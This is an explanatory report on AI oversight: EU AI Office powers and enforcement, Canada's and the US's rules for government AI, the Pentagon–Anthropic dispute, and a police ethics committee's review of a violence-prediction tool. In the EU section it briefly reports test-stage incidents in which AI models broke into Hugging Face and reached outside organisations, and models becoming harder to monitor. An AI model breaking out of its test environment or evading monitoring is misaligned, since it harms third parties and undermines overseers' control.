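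National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. It must entrust this work to the Office, which investigates and helps prepare the decisions that the Commission adopts.

Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

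### From a request to a recall

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. Suppose a company reports that its new model can't help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and the Office doubts this.

The Office would first request information, such as the company's test results, under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can fine a company for refusing or for sending misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be safe.

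If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, and can appoint some of them to do the testing. The company must provide access, which can include the source code. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026.

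If the tests show a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to demand better safeguards. In an extreme case it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can try to avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. Binding commitments could fix a problem years before a court case ended, but Christoph warns that if the Office settles for vague assurances, companies will conclude that these are enough.

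The maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion. But a company doesn't need the Office's approval before it releases a model, so the Office has to find a problem and pursue it, which takes people and time.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider revision of EU digital law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the proposal to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance harder than expected.

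The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 12 or 16 months, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They did not weaken or delay the powers over general-purpose models. Models already on the market before August 2025 have a separate deadline, which Wilson Sonsini gives as August 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply | Delayed in 2026? |
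|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Power to request information, evaluate models, demand measures and impose fines | No |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes, by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Yes, by 12 months |

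The Office also gained exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms. It would supervise ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while a national authority would usually supervise a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's authority must report serious incidents directly to it, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

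### The first four months

Before August 2026, the Office could only request access to AI models. The Commission spent months waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access if needed once the new powers took effect.

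The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

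The July incidents gave the Office its first difficult cases. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

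In September Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

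The clearest advantage the Office has shown over the British institute so far is that it can threaten a fine when a company voluntarily provides too little information, while the institute can only ask again.

The Office has not yet gone much further. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public example of the Office forcing a company to open a model for testing, or of the Commission fining a model maker under the Act.

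The AI Office's slow start isn't unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms started to take the rules more seriously.

A shortage of staff could slow the AI Office more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, though the two figures may partly describe the same team. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising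 general-purpose models by 2030.

Draft procedural rules from October would give a small team more time in cases involving companies such as Google and Meta. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Does the Act cover laboratory accidents?

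The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts the incidents out of the Office's reach.

The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires makers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would find it harder to use the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market.

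The Commission's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since a model that attacks another company's servers does the same damage whether or not anyone has bought it yet. But the exemption is broad, and a court might well side with the companies. The Office could then examine a model in detail once it was on sale, but would have little authority before then, when this year's worst accidents happened.

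### Trade and industrial policy

Because the Office is part of the Commission, it is exposed to priorities other than its own. Its founding decision also gives it the job of speeding up the use of trustworthy AI and contributing to European competitiveness. Britain created its Food Standards Agency partly to end a similar conflict of duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who speaks for the Office, is responsible for "tech sovereignty", an EU strategy that combines regulation with economic ambitions. The AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, opened its November meeting with news of an innovation month and an AI adoption summit. Then the EU's special envoy for industrial AI explained how to get more companies to use AI. A European company struggling with its paperwork could expect some sympathy from the Office, though none of this proves that the Office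 is lenient.

American companies have a different kind of leverage, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. Trump threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google, according to Stan. Commissioners deciding whether to fine OpenAI will know that a fine might lead to tariffs that hurt European carmakers.

The argument for keeping the Office inside the Commission is that the Commission has long experience of enforcing competition law against large companies and can shut a product out of the whole EU market. Christoph also points to the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly, some of which are understaffed. National governments have also been slow to act on AI. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcing the Act would be.

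These are good arguments for enforcing the rules centrally, but an independent EU agency could also do that. It would still face tariff threats, though its leaders would have no trade deal of their own to protect. The evaluation unit has 36 people, which casts doubt on the claim that the Commission's size gives the Office more resources. The stronger argument for keeping the Office in the Commission is that a new agency would take years to build the Commission's authority, and the Office needs some of that authority now.

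Campaigners, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November asking them to enforce the law fully. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also pointed out that the law's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

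### Protecting the job and protecting the unit

The AI Act protects the Office's work much better than the Office itself. The Commission can't stop supervising general-purpose models just because a new commissioner wants to. It would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the national governments would have to agree. That is a real obstacle, but the EU can change the Act fairly quickly when its institutions want the same thing. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

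The Office's organisation is easier to change. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so any reference to the Office legally means the Commission. The Commission must entrust the work to the Office but remains free to organise its own departments. In the founding decision, the Commission anticipated that it might revise the decision once the Act had passed.

If a future Commission moved the evaluators to its competition department and the remaining staff to a team that promotes European AI, OpenAI would have the same duties and the Commission could still fine it. But the people who knew how to test its models might leave during the move, and replacing them could take years. Public Health England's duties similarly survived its closure. The British regulator that MPs have proposed would face the same problem if Parliament defined its tasks but let ministers decide its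 form.

The Office's survival so far is very weak evidence that the arrangement works. It is less than three years old, and for most of that time it had no power to punish anyone. It has outlasted Thierry Breton, the commissioner who signed the founding decision, but it has only worked under one Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. In the British data, regulators were less likely to be abolished than most other kinds of body, but they were separate organisations, and the Office is part of a department.

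In the American data, the risk of abolition peaked at about five years of age. The Office will be that old in early 2029, and the current Commission's term ends later that year.

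## Rules for government buying and use of AI in Canada and the United States

The EU's AI Office usually deals with a model only after a company has started selling it. A government can act earlier with AI it buys or builds for its own use, because it can forbid its departments to switch on a system until they have completed certain checks. Canada has had such a rule since 2019 for decisions about individuals and businesses. The United States adopted a broader one in 2024, and a new administration rewrote it a year later. In both countries the rule comes from an office that oversees departments' spending, which gives officials a practical reason to take it seriously.

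### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board, a committee of Canadian ministers, controls federal spending and sets management rules for departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. The government launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

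The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes a broad view of what counts as helping to make a decision. Software that only summarises an applicant's file for an officer must comply with the directive, even though the officer decides. A chatbot that directs people to government websites doesn't have to comply, and neither does a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age, since the program replaces no one's judgement.

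The department responsible for a system fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results before the system goes into use. The score places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties. The main ones under the 2023 version of the directive were:

| Level | Expected impact | Peer review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
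| I | Little or none | None | The system may decide | None |
| II | Moderate | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III | High | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's top official |
| IV | Very high | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also tell people that it uses the system, study how the system affects different groups, and explain the decision to anyone refused a benefit or service.

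### A pay assistant goes through the questionnaire

Canada's federal government introduced the Phoenix pay system in 2016, and it has paid large numbers of public servants the wrong amounts. At the end of 2024 the backlog was 383,000 transactions, more than half of them over a year old, according to iNFOnews. The procurement department, which runs the pay service, proposed an AI assistant to help its compensation agents process old cases faster.

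Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes how the department's prototype assistant would help agents with pay cases, starting with employees who had temporarily filled a higher-paid job. The assistant would gather the relevant data from Phoenix, compare it with pay rules and collective agreements, and point out anything that didn't match, such as a salary that was wrong for the employee's grade. The agent would then check the reasoning and decide what to do. In early use, the time agents spent on such cases fell by an average of 22 percent.

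The department's answers to the risk questions added up to 54 points. Intense public scrutiny of the pay system added three points, for example, and using personal information added four. Another set of questions covers the precautions a department plans to take, such as recording the system's recommendations or letting staff override them. The assistant scored 38 points on those questions.

An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for precautions, and these maximums appear to have applied here. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions, its risk score is reduced by 15 percent. The assistant earned about 83 percent, so its risk score fell from 54 to 46 after rounding. That is about 37 percent of the maximum, which is within the Level II range of 26 to 50 percent.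 The assistant would have been Level II even without the reduction, because 54 points is 43 percent of the maximum.

At Level II, the department had to get at least one expert to review the assistant, publish the review or a summary, and tell employees about the system. It did not need anyone's approval to switch the assistant on. The directive would also have allowed the software to decide cases on its own, but the department had chosen to leave every decision to its agents.

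### What the score measures

The assistant got 31 of its 54 risk points from questions about how sensitive the data was, who had collected it and how many systems it came from. It got only nine from questions about how badly a decision could affect people, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them.

Some of the department's answers are hard to accept. It wrote that the decisions would have little or no effect on anyone's economic interests, although they concern whether people receive the right pay. Its explanation discusses savings for the government and better service. It expected a moderate effect on health and well-being, by which it meant less tedious work for compensation agents. Neither answer mentions employees who had waited more than a year for the correct salary.

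Two other answers contradict each other. The department told the questionnaire's designers that the assistant would connect to other computer systems, which added four risk points. Later it claimed a point for using information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

These problems did not change the result. Without the doubtful point, the assistant would still have had 37 points for precautions, just above the 36.8 it needed for the discount. With the discount, it would have needed about 76 risk points to reach Level III, and correcting one or two answers would have left it far short. But answers like these could let a system closer to the boundary avoid needing a senior official's approval, and the department responsible for the system answers the questions itself.

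The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says that a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about precautions, because the department gets no credit for something it may not be doing. But for questions about risk, it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to investigate them.

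The questionnaire has also grown, from 51 to 65 questions on risk and from 34 to 41 on precautions, so results from different years are difficult to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance tool gives a score of 30 and places the tool at Level I, with no peer review or public notice. Another tool for the same benefit scored only 27 but was placed at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that tool. The likely reason is a change in the maximum score, since the level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum.

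The pay project went ahead. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’* reports that the department gave what seems to be the same assistant 160,000 cases to clear in 15 months. Alex Benay, the official in charge, told iNFOnews that two boards would oversee the department's use of AI and that it was considering an outside review with published results. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* is a later, separate assessment of a search tool that finds the policies relevant to a pay case.

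While he was Canada's chief information officer, Benay told a parliamentary committee about the work on the directive and the questionnaire, and described a new government list of 74 approved AI suppliers, according to openparliament.ca. When a department licenses a company's software for automated decisions, the directive requires the contract to preserve the government's right to test the software during an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors. The British testing institute has no such right over the models it examines.

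### Who has to comply, and who checks

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law, so compliance is voluntary for the agency that makes decisions about nearly every Canadian's taxes. The directive applies to the defence department but not to the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, research that doesn't affect real clients, and older systems that haven't changed significantly since April 2020. A pilot project must comply as soon as its results contribute to decisions about real people.

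A department that can't meet a requirement may ask a government-wide review board for an exception. The department's chief information officer and the senior official in charge of the project must approve the request first. This is better than letting a project manager quietly skip a step, because two named people have to sign the reasons for the exception.

Departments were slow to publish assessments. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, counted only 18 in 2024, five years after the launch. Departments may still have been following the rule, because most government software doesn't make or support decisions about individuals. But without a full list of systems, nobody outside government could tell which assessments were missing.

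The immigration department had published seven algorithmic impact assessments by September 2023, more than any other department. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a member of Parliament, puts all seven at Level II. The department reported that nobody had found it or any employee in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score in the government's latest review of how departments manage themselves.

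One of the seven shows that a perfect score can mean little. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software to sort visa applications from abroad and to approve part of the simple ones automatically. In January 2022, it published the assessment along with a 2018 review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The review predates the directive, and the department acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires. The department also updated the software's two existing models that month and added a third for applicants from all other countries, so the review was older than the system in use.

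Peer reviewers may also be close to the people they review. Canada's foreign ministry reviewed the immigration department's software for young people's work permits, according to the Government of Canada's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model*. The rules allow another department to do the review at Level II. A colleague from another department may understand the work better than a professor would, but probably has less reason to publish something embarrassing. In January 2025 the government issued its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* to make reviews more consistent.

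Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has kept one important limit that Level II doesn't require. According to its *Question Period Note*, the department's AI tools can approve parts of an application but can't refuse one or recommend refusal. This prevents the most obvious injustice, refusal by a computer, but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Applicants whose cases the software doesn't classify as straightforward wait for an officer, while others get part of their approval automatically.

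The Treasury Board could in theory respond to a breach of the directive with any measure it considers appropriate under Canada's main law on public money. People whose visa or pay is at stake cannot impose a penalty, but they can still challenge the decision itself in the usual ways.

### The revised directive and the register

The Treasury Board's staff review the directive every couple of years, and this has let it keep up with the technology. In 2023 they extended it to systems that affect the government's own employees, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. Without that change, the pay assistant might not have needed an assessment.

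The latest revision took effect on 24 June 2025 and placed more demands on senior officials and on testing. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled a system, then use those records to correct it. It also proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how the system met the rules and send it to the Treasury Board's staff before launch. Under the rules then in force, a department could launch a Level II system without sending the centre of government anything beyond what it published.

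Systems that predate the revision had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which a consultancy publishes.

In November 2025 the Canadian government also published its first list of federal AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports more than 400 entries from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use. The oldest system dates from 1994. The register leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Officials assembled it from existing government material, including impact assessments and answers to Parliament, and called it an early version.

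*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what a tool does and who built it, but include very little about its users' discretion, their training or how they handle uncertain results. The paper warns that registers like this could become a "performative compliance exercise", in which the government shows people its systems without giving them a way to contest the results.

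The criticism is fair for the decisions that affect individuals, but the register could still help enforcement, mainly because anyone can now compare its list of systems with the list of published assessments and ask about the gaps. That comparison would be much easier if each entry gave the system's impact level or explained why the directive didn't apply.

The small team responsible for the directive may soon be further from the people who control the budget. In September 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada announced a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, which will take over some functions of the Treasury Board's staff. If the team moves there, it will work alongside the people responsible for completing digital projects.

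### The American memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies are run, issued the first detailed American rules in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10 covered agencies' use of AI, and M-24-18, issued that autumn, covered buying it. President Trump ordered a revision of both in his first week back in office. On 3 April 2025 the budget office replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying.

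The old rules had little time to work before they were replaced. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum practices in M-24-10, four months before its replacement. The buying memorandum applied to new invitations to bid from 23 March 2025, 11 days before it was replaced.

| | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in each agency, to promote AI and manage its risks | Kept, with more emphasis on adoption |
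| Governance boards | In large agencies, under the deputy head | Kept |
| Uses that need extra checks | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Checks before use | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation | Impact assessment with an independent review, testing |
| Checks during use | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Kept |
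| Discrimination | A separate duty to find and reduce it | No separate duty, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, an opt-out where practical | Human review and appeals, but no general opt-out |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer, in writing, with a report to the budget office | Kept, with a separate exemption for small pilots |
| Contract terms | Data rights, testing, protection against dependence on one supplier | Much the same, plus a preference for American AI |

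An agency must still name a responsible official, list its AI systems, assess the risky ones and stop using those that don't meet the minimum practices. It no longer has a specific duty to look for algorithmic discrimination or to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions.

The rules' history helps explain why they changed less than the change of party would suggest. In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump had ordered agencies to list their AI systems, and Congress later wrote the inventories into law. The new administration could therefore accept most of the structure as its own. It also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and each agency already had a chief AI officer who could work on this.

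The official who is supposed to spread AI through a US agency can also waive its safeguards, which creates a conflict. The formal grounds for a waiver are narrow. The officer must conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's critical work. But an officer who is enthusiastic about AI will find obstacles unacceptable more often than a cautious one. Canada sends requests for exceptions to a board outside the department, which seems safer.

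The American rules also cover less everyday work than the Canadian directive. They treat a system as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency could plausibly argue that the Canadian pay assistant would not qualify, because a trained agent checks each recommendation. Canada required the questionnaire for the same tool simply because it helps the agent decide. But the American rules cover physical safety as well as administrative decisions, so they would apply to AI that controls a dam.

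### Checking the inventories

The minimum practices in M-25-21 became binding on 3 April 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether agencies comply, because agencies themselves decide which systems are high-impact and write the inventories.

The Government Accountability Office had already reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with these inventories had left out information or got it wrong. Omissions matter because a system missing from an inventory will probably not be assessed either.

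In July 2025 the auditors reported that uses of AI at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI from 32 to 282. Both reports came out before the 2026 deadline, so they measure the chief AI officers' workload rather than the quality of their checks. A board under a deputy secretary can properly examine a dozen difficult systems a year, but with several hundred it will mostly be reviewing paperwork.

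The budget office can also add requirements that have little to do with safety. In December 2025, following an order by Trump against what he called "woke AI", it told agencies that their contracts for large language models must commit suppliers to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Biden administration likewise required companies that wanted federal money to accept the government's view of how AI should behave.

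### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military is the largest buyer in the federal government, and the budget office's rules exempt its national security systems. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, announced the military's own principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

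The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon unit, was responsible for putting the principles into practice. The Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and the new office published a toolkit for project teams the following year. The principles set goals for those teams but gave the responsible AI staff no general power to stop a purchase. A separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons is stricter, requiring senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use.

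In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the Pentagon's ability to check such systems by cutting the office that oversees independent testing of weapons, including those with AI, from 94 people to about 45. He did not have to change any principles to do this.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's product. Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop those limits. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

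The Pentagon made a serious argument that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military operations, though officials said they did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Commanders can't stop during a crisis to ask a software company whether a mission complies with its terms of service. Few people would want a supplier whose values differ from their own to have a veto over missions.

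That argument justifies buying from another company, but not the penalty, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. The official reason for the penalty, a risk of sabotage, is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the Pentagon had been using the company's models on classified networks and had wanted to continue on broader terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. As a result, that spring Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

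OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the penalty, and said the contract contained similar limits. If so, the dispute was partly about who gets to enforce the limits. Other suppliers had now seen that a refusal could lead to a penalty, so a safety team at one of them would find it harder to argue for a restriction that the military disliked.

### How a rule changes a decision

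The Canadian and American rules suggest that an ethics unit that wants to influence what its government buys should start with whoever controls the money. When Canada's Treasury Board or the US budget office issues a rule, every department has to deal with it, whereas a small unit in one ministry can only ask departments to follow its advice.

Somebody in each department then has to be personally responsible. A department can easily forget a general promise to consider ethical risks, but an assistant deputy minister who must approve an assessment may read it first. The assessment has to be written down so that people can later check what officials knew. Publishing it lets outsiders find mistakes, as the pay assistant's contradictory answers show. Britain's transparency records offer some of this, although they describe systems without scoring them.

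The power to refuse an AI system is the one governments have been most reluctant to create. In Canada it begins only at Level III, and the immigration department's first seven systems were all below that level. The American rule is stronger because agencies must stop using a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices, but each agency judges its own compliance and can grant itself a waiver.

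Critics say such procedures turn into paperwork, and a good deal of evidence supports this. A department with an outdated review got a perfect score. The questionnaire rewards ignorance about risks. Officials can learn which answers keep a project at Level II, and suppliers will sell them help with the form. A committee that discusses each system separately, like the one that advises West Midlands Police, can ask difficult questions that a standard form leaves out.

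Still, the paperwork has some value even when it bores the people filling it in. The pay assistant's designers had to decide in advance whether agents could override it and whether it would keep a record of its advice. They also had to disclose publicly that they planned no process for clients to challenge a decision. A union or journalist can use that disclosure. Without the form, the union or journalist would have had to discover the system and then fight for its documents under freedom of information law.

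How often the steps change a project is a better test of whether they matter. Departments could report how many systems they had redesigned, delayed or abandoned after an assessment, and the central office could recheck a random sample of the answers each year. If hundreds of assessments led to no changes, the critics would be right. The rechecks would also make officials more careful with all the forms, since they wouldn't know which ones the office would choose.

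## The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has to explain many of its systems to a committee made up mostly of outsiders. Its members can ask whatever they like, whereas Canadian departments assess their own systems with a standard questionnaire. The committee can't stop a project, but it publishes its advice. In 2020 it advised the force to drop a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence.

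### How the committee works

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools such as crime forecasts. In 2019, the force and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, created a committee to advise them on the lab's projects. The commissioner's office, West Midlands PCC, announced that the committee would help make ethics and people's rights central to the lab's work.

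West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) sets out the committee's original rules. Members typically include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and representatives of the force and the commissioner. They are unpaid and usually meet four times a year. The commissioner appoints most of them with the chief constable's agreement. The two can remove a member only if both agree and give the member written reasons.

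A project goes to the force's senior managers first and then to the committee. The lab's staff present it, answer questions and leave the room while the members discuss their advice. The members can approve the project, approve it with minor or major amendments, advise rejecting it, or ask for more information. If a tool is already in use, they can also advise the force to continue or change course.

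The chief constable makes the final decision on a project, but needs the commissioner's consent if it is not purely operational. Both must consider the committee's advice, but neither has to follow it. If they reject it, they must tell the committee and will "ordinarily" give reasons, unless the reasons are confidential. In exceptional cases, such as national security or great urgency, the chief constable can bypass the committee, but must tell the commissioner why.

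### The tool for predicting violence

One of the committee's hardest cases came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces with Home Office funding and help from the consultancy Accenture. The project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes software that would score people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The software would use crime, intelligence and custody records. The project team considered it nearly ready for use.

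According to the November 2019 minutes, West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2019), a superintendent told the members that the data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 would commit such an offence. Of every 100 people the tool identified as high risk, 54 would supposedly do so. Almost all the members thought this rate was very low, because the police might intervene in the lives of the other 46 for no good reason. The members had seen no legal advice and wanted evidence that officers would learn something new from the tool. They voted unanimously to ask for more information.

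They might have worried instead that the tool's results were too good to be true, but according to the minutes, nobody asked about this. If 1,300 out of 2.4 million people commit an offence, 100 people chosen at random will include about 0.05 of them on average. The tool appeared to be about 1,000 times better than chance at predicting a very rare event.

In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee about a coding error in the definition of the data used to train the tool. In its July submission, it said the real success rate was "significantly lower" than the 54 in 100 it had reported for the West Midlands or the 74 in 100 for West Yorkshire. With the data it had, the project could not predict a first offence with a gun or knife with any precision.

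The project's own team found the error while preparing the tool for use, after the committee and apparently an internal reviewer had missed it. The committee may still have prevented some harm by withholding its approval in November, when the team thought the tool was almost finished, but the team might well have found the error before launch anyway.

In July the team proposed a less ambitious use for the software. Police already chose people for help or attention under a knife crime programme called Guardian, and the software would help officers decide whom to prioritise. The team tested this on past data, using a list of 65 people. The last row below follows from the first two.

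| Group | People | Later committed serious violence | Did so with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the police list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also flagged by the tool | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not flagged by the tool | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

Officers who focused on the 29 people the tool flagged would have missed 11 of the 24 who went on to commit serious violence. In groups this small, the difference between 45 and 31 percent could easily be due to chance. The team called the results preliminary and said the tool was not ready.

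On 1 July the committee unanimously advised rejecting the project, according to the minutes in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020). The committee still didn't know how the tool would improve decisions, why the team thought it was accurate enough, or what would protect young people from harmful interventions. One member felt that the team was pushing the project forward "no matter what".

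At the same meeting, the members supported a tool for finding modern slavery, with minor amendments, and two tools for investigating exploitation, with major amendments. They asked for more information about three other projects. The lab had already dropped an eighth project because its data could not predict violence from reports of community tension, and the members praised the lab for doing so.

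The team paused the violence tool. In November 2021 the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) presented a separate tool for violent crime that did not use predictive modelling. The coding error had already ruled out the original version, so the committee's rejection could only have affected the revised one. But the team had been looking for a way to save the project, and the committee gave the force a reason to stop.

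### Why publishing the advice matters

The rejection had no legal force, but it was public, because the commissioner's office publishes the committee's minutes, advice and briefing papers, apart from confidential material. If the chief constable had used the violence tool anyway, a journalist could have asked why the force was ignoring a unanimous objection, and a lawyer for someone the tool had wrongly identified could have raised the same objection in court.

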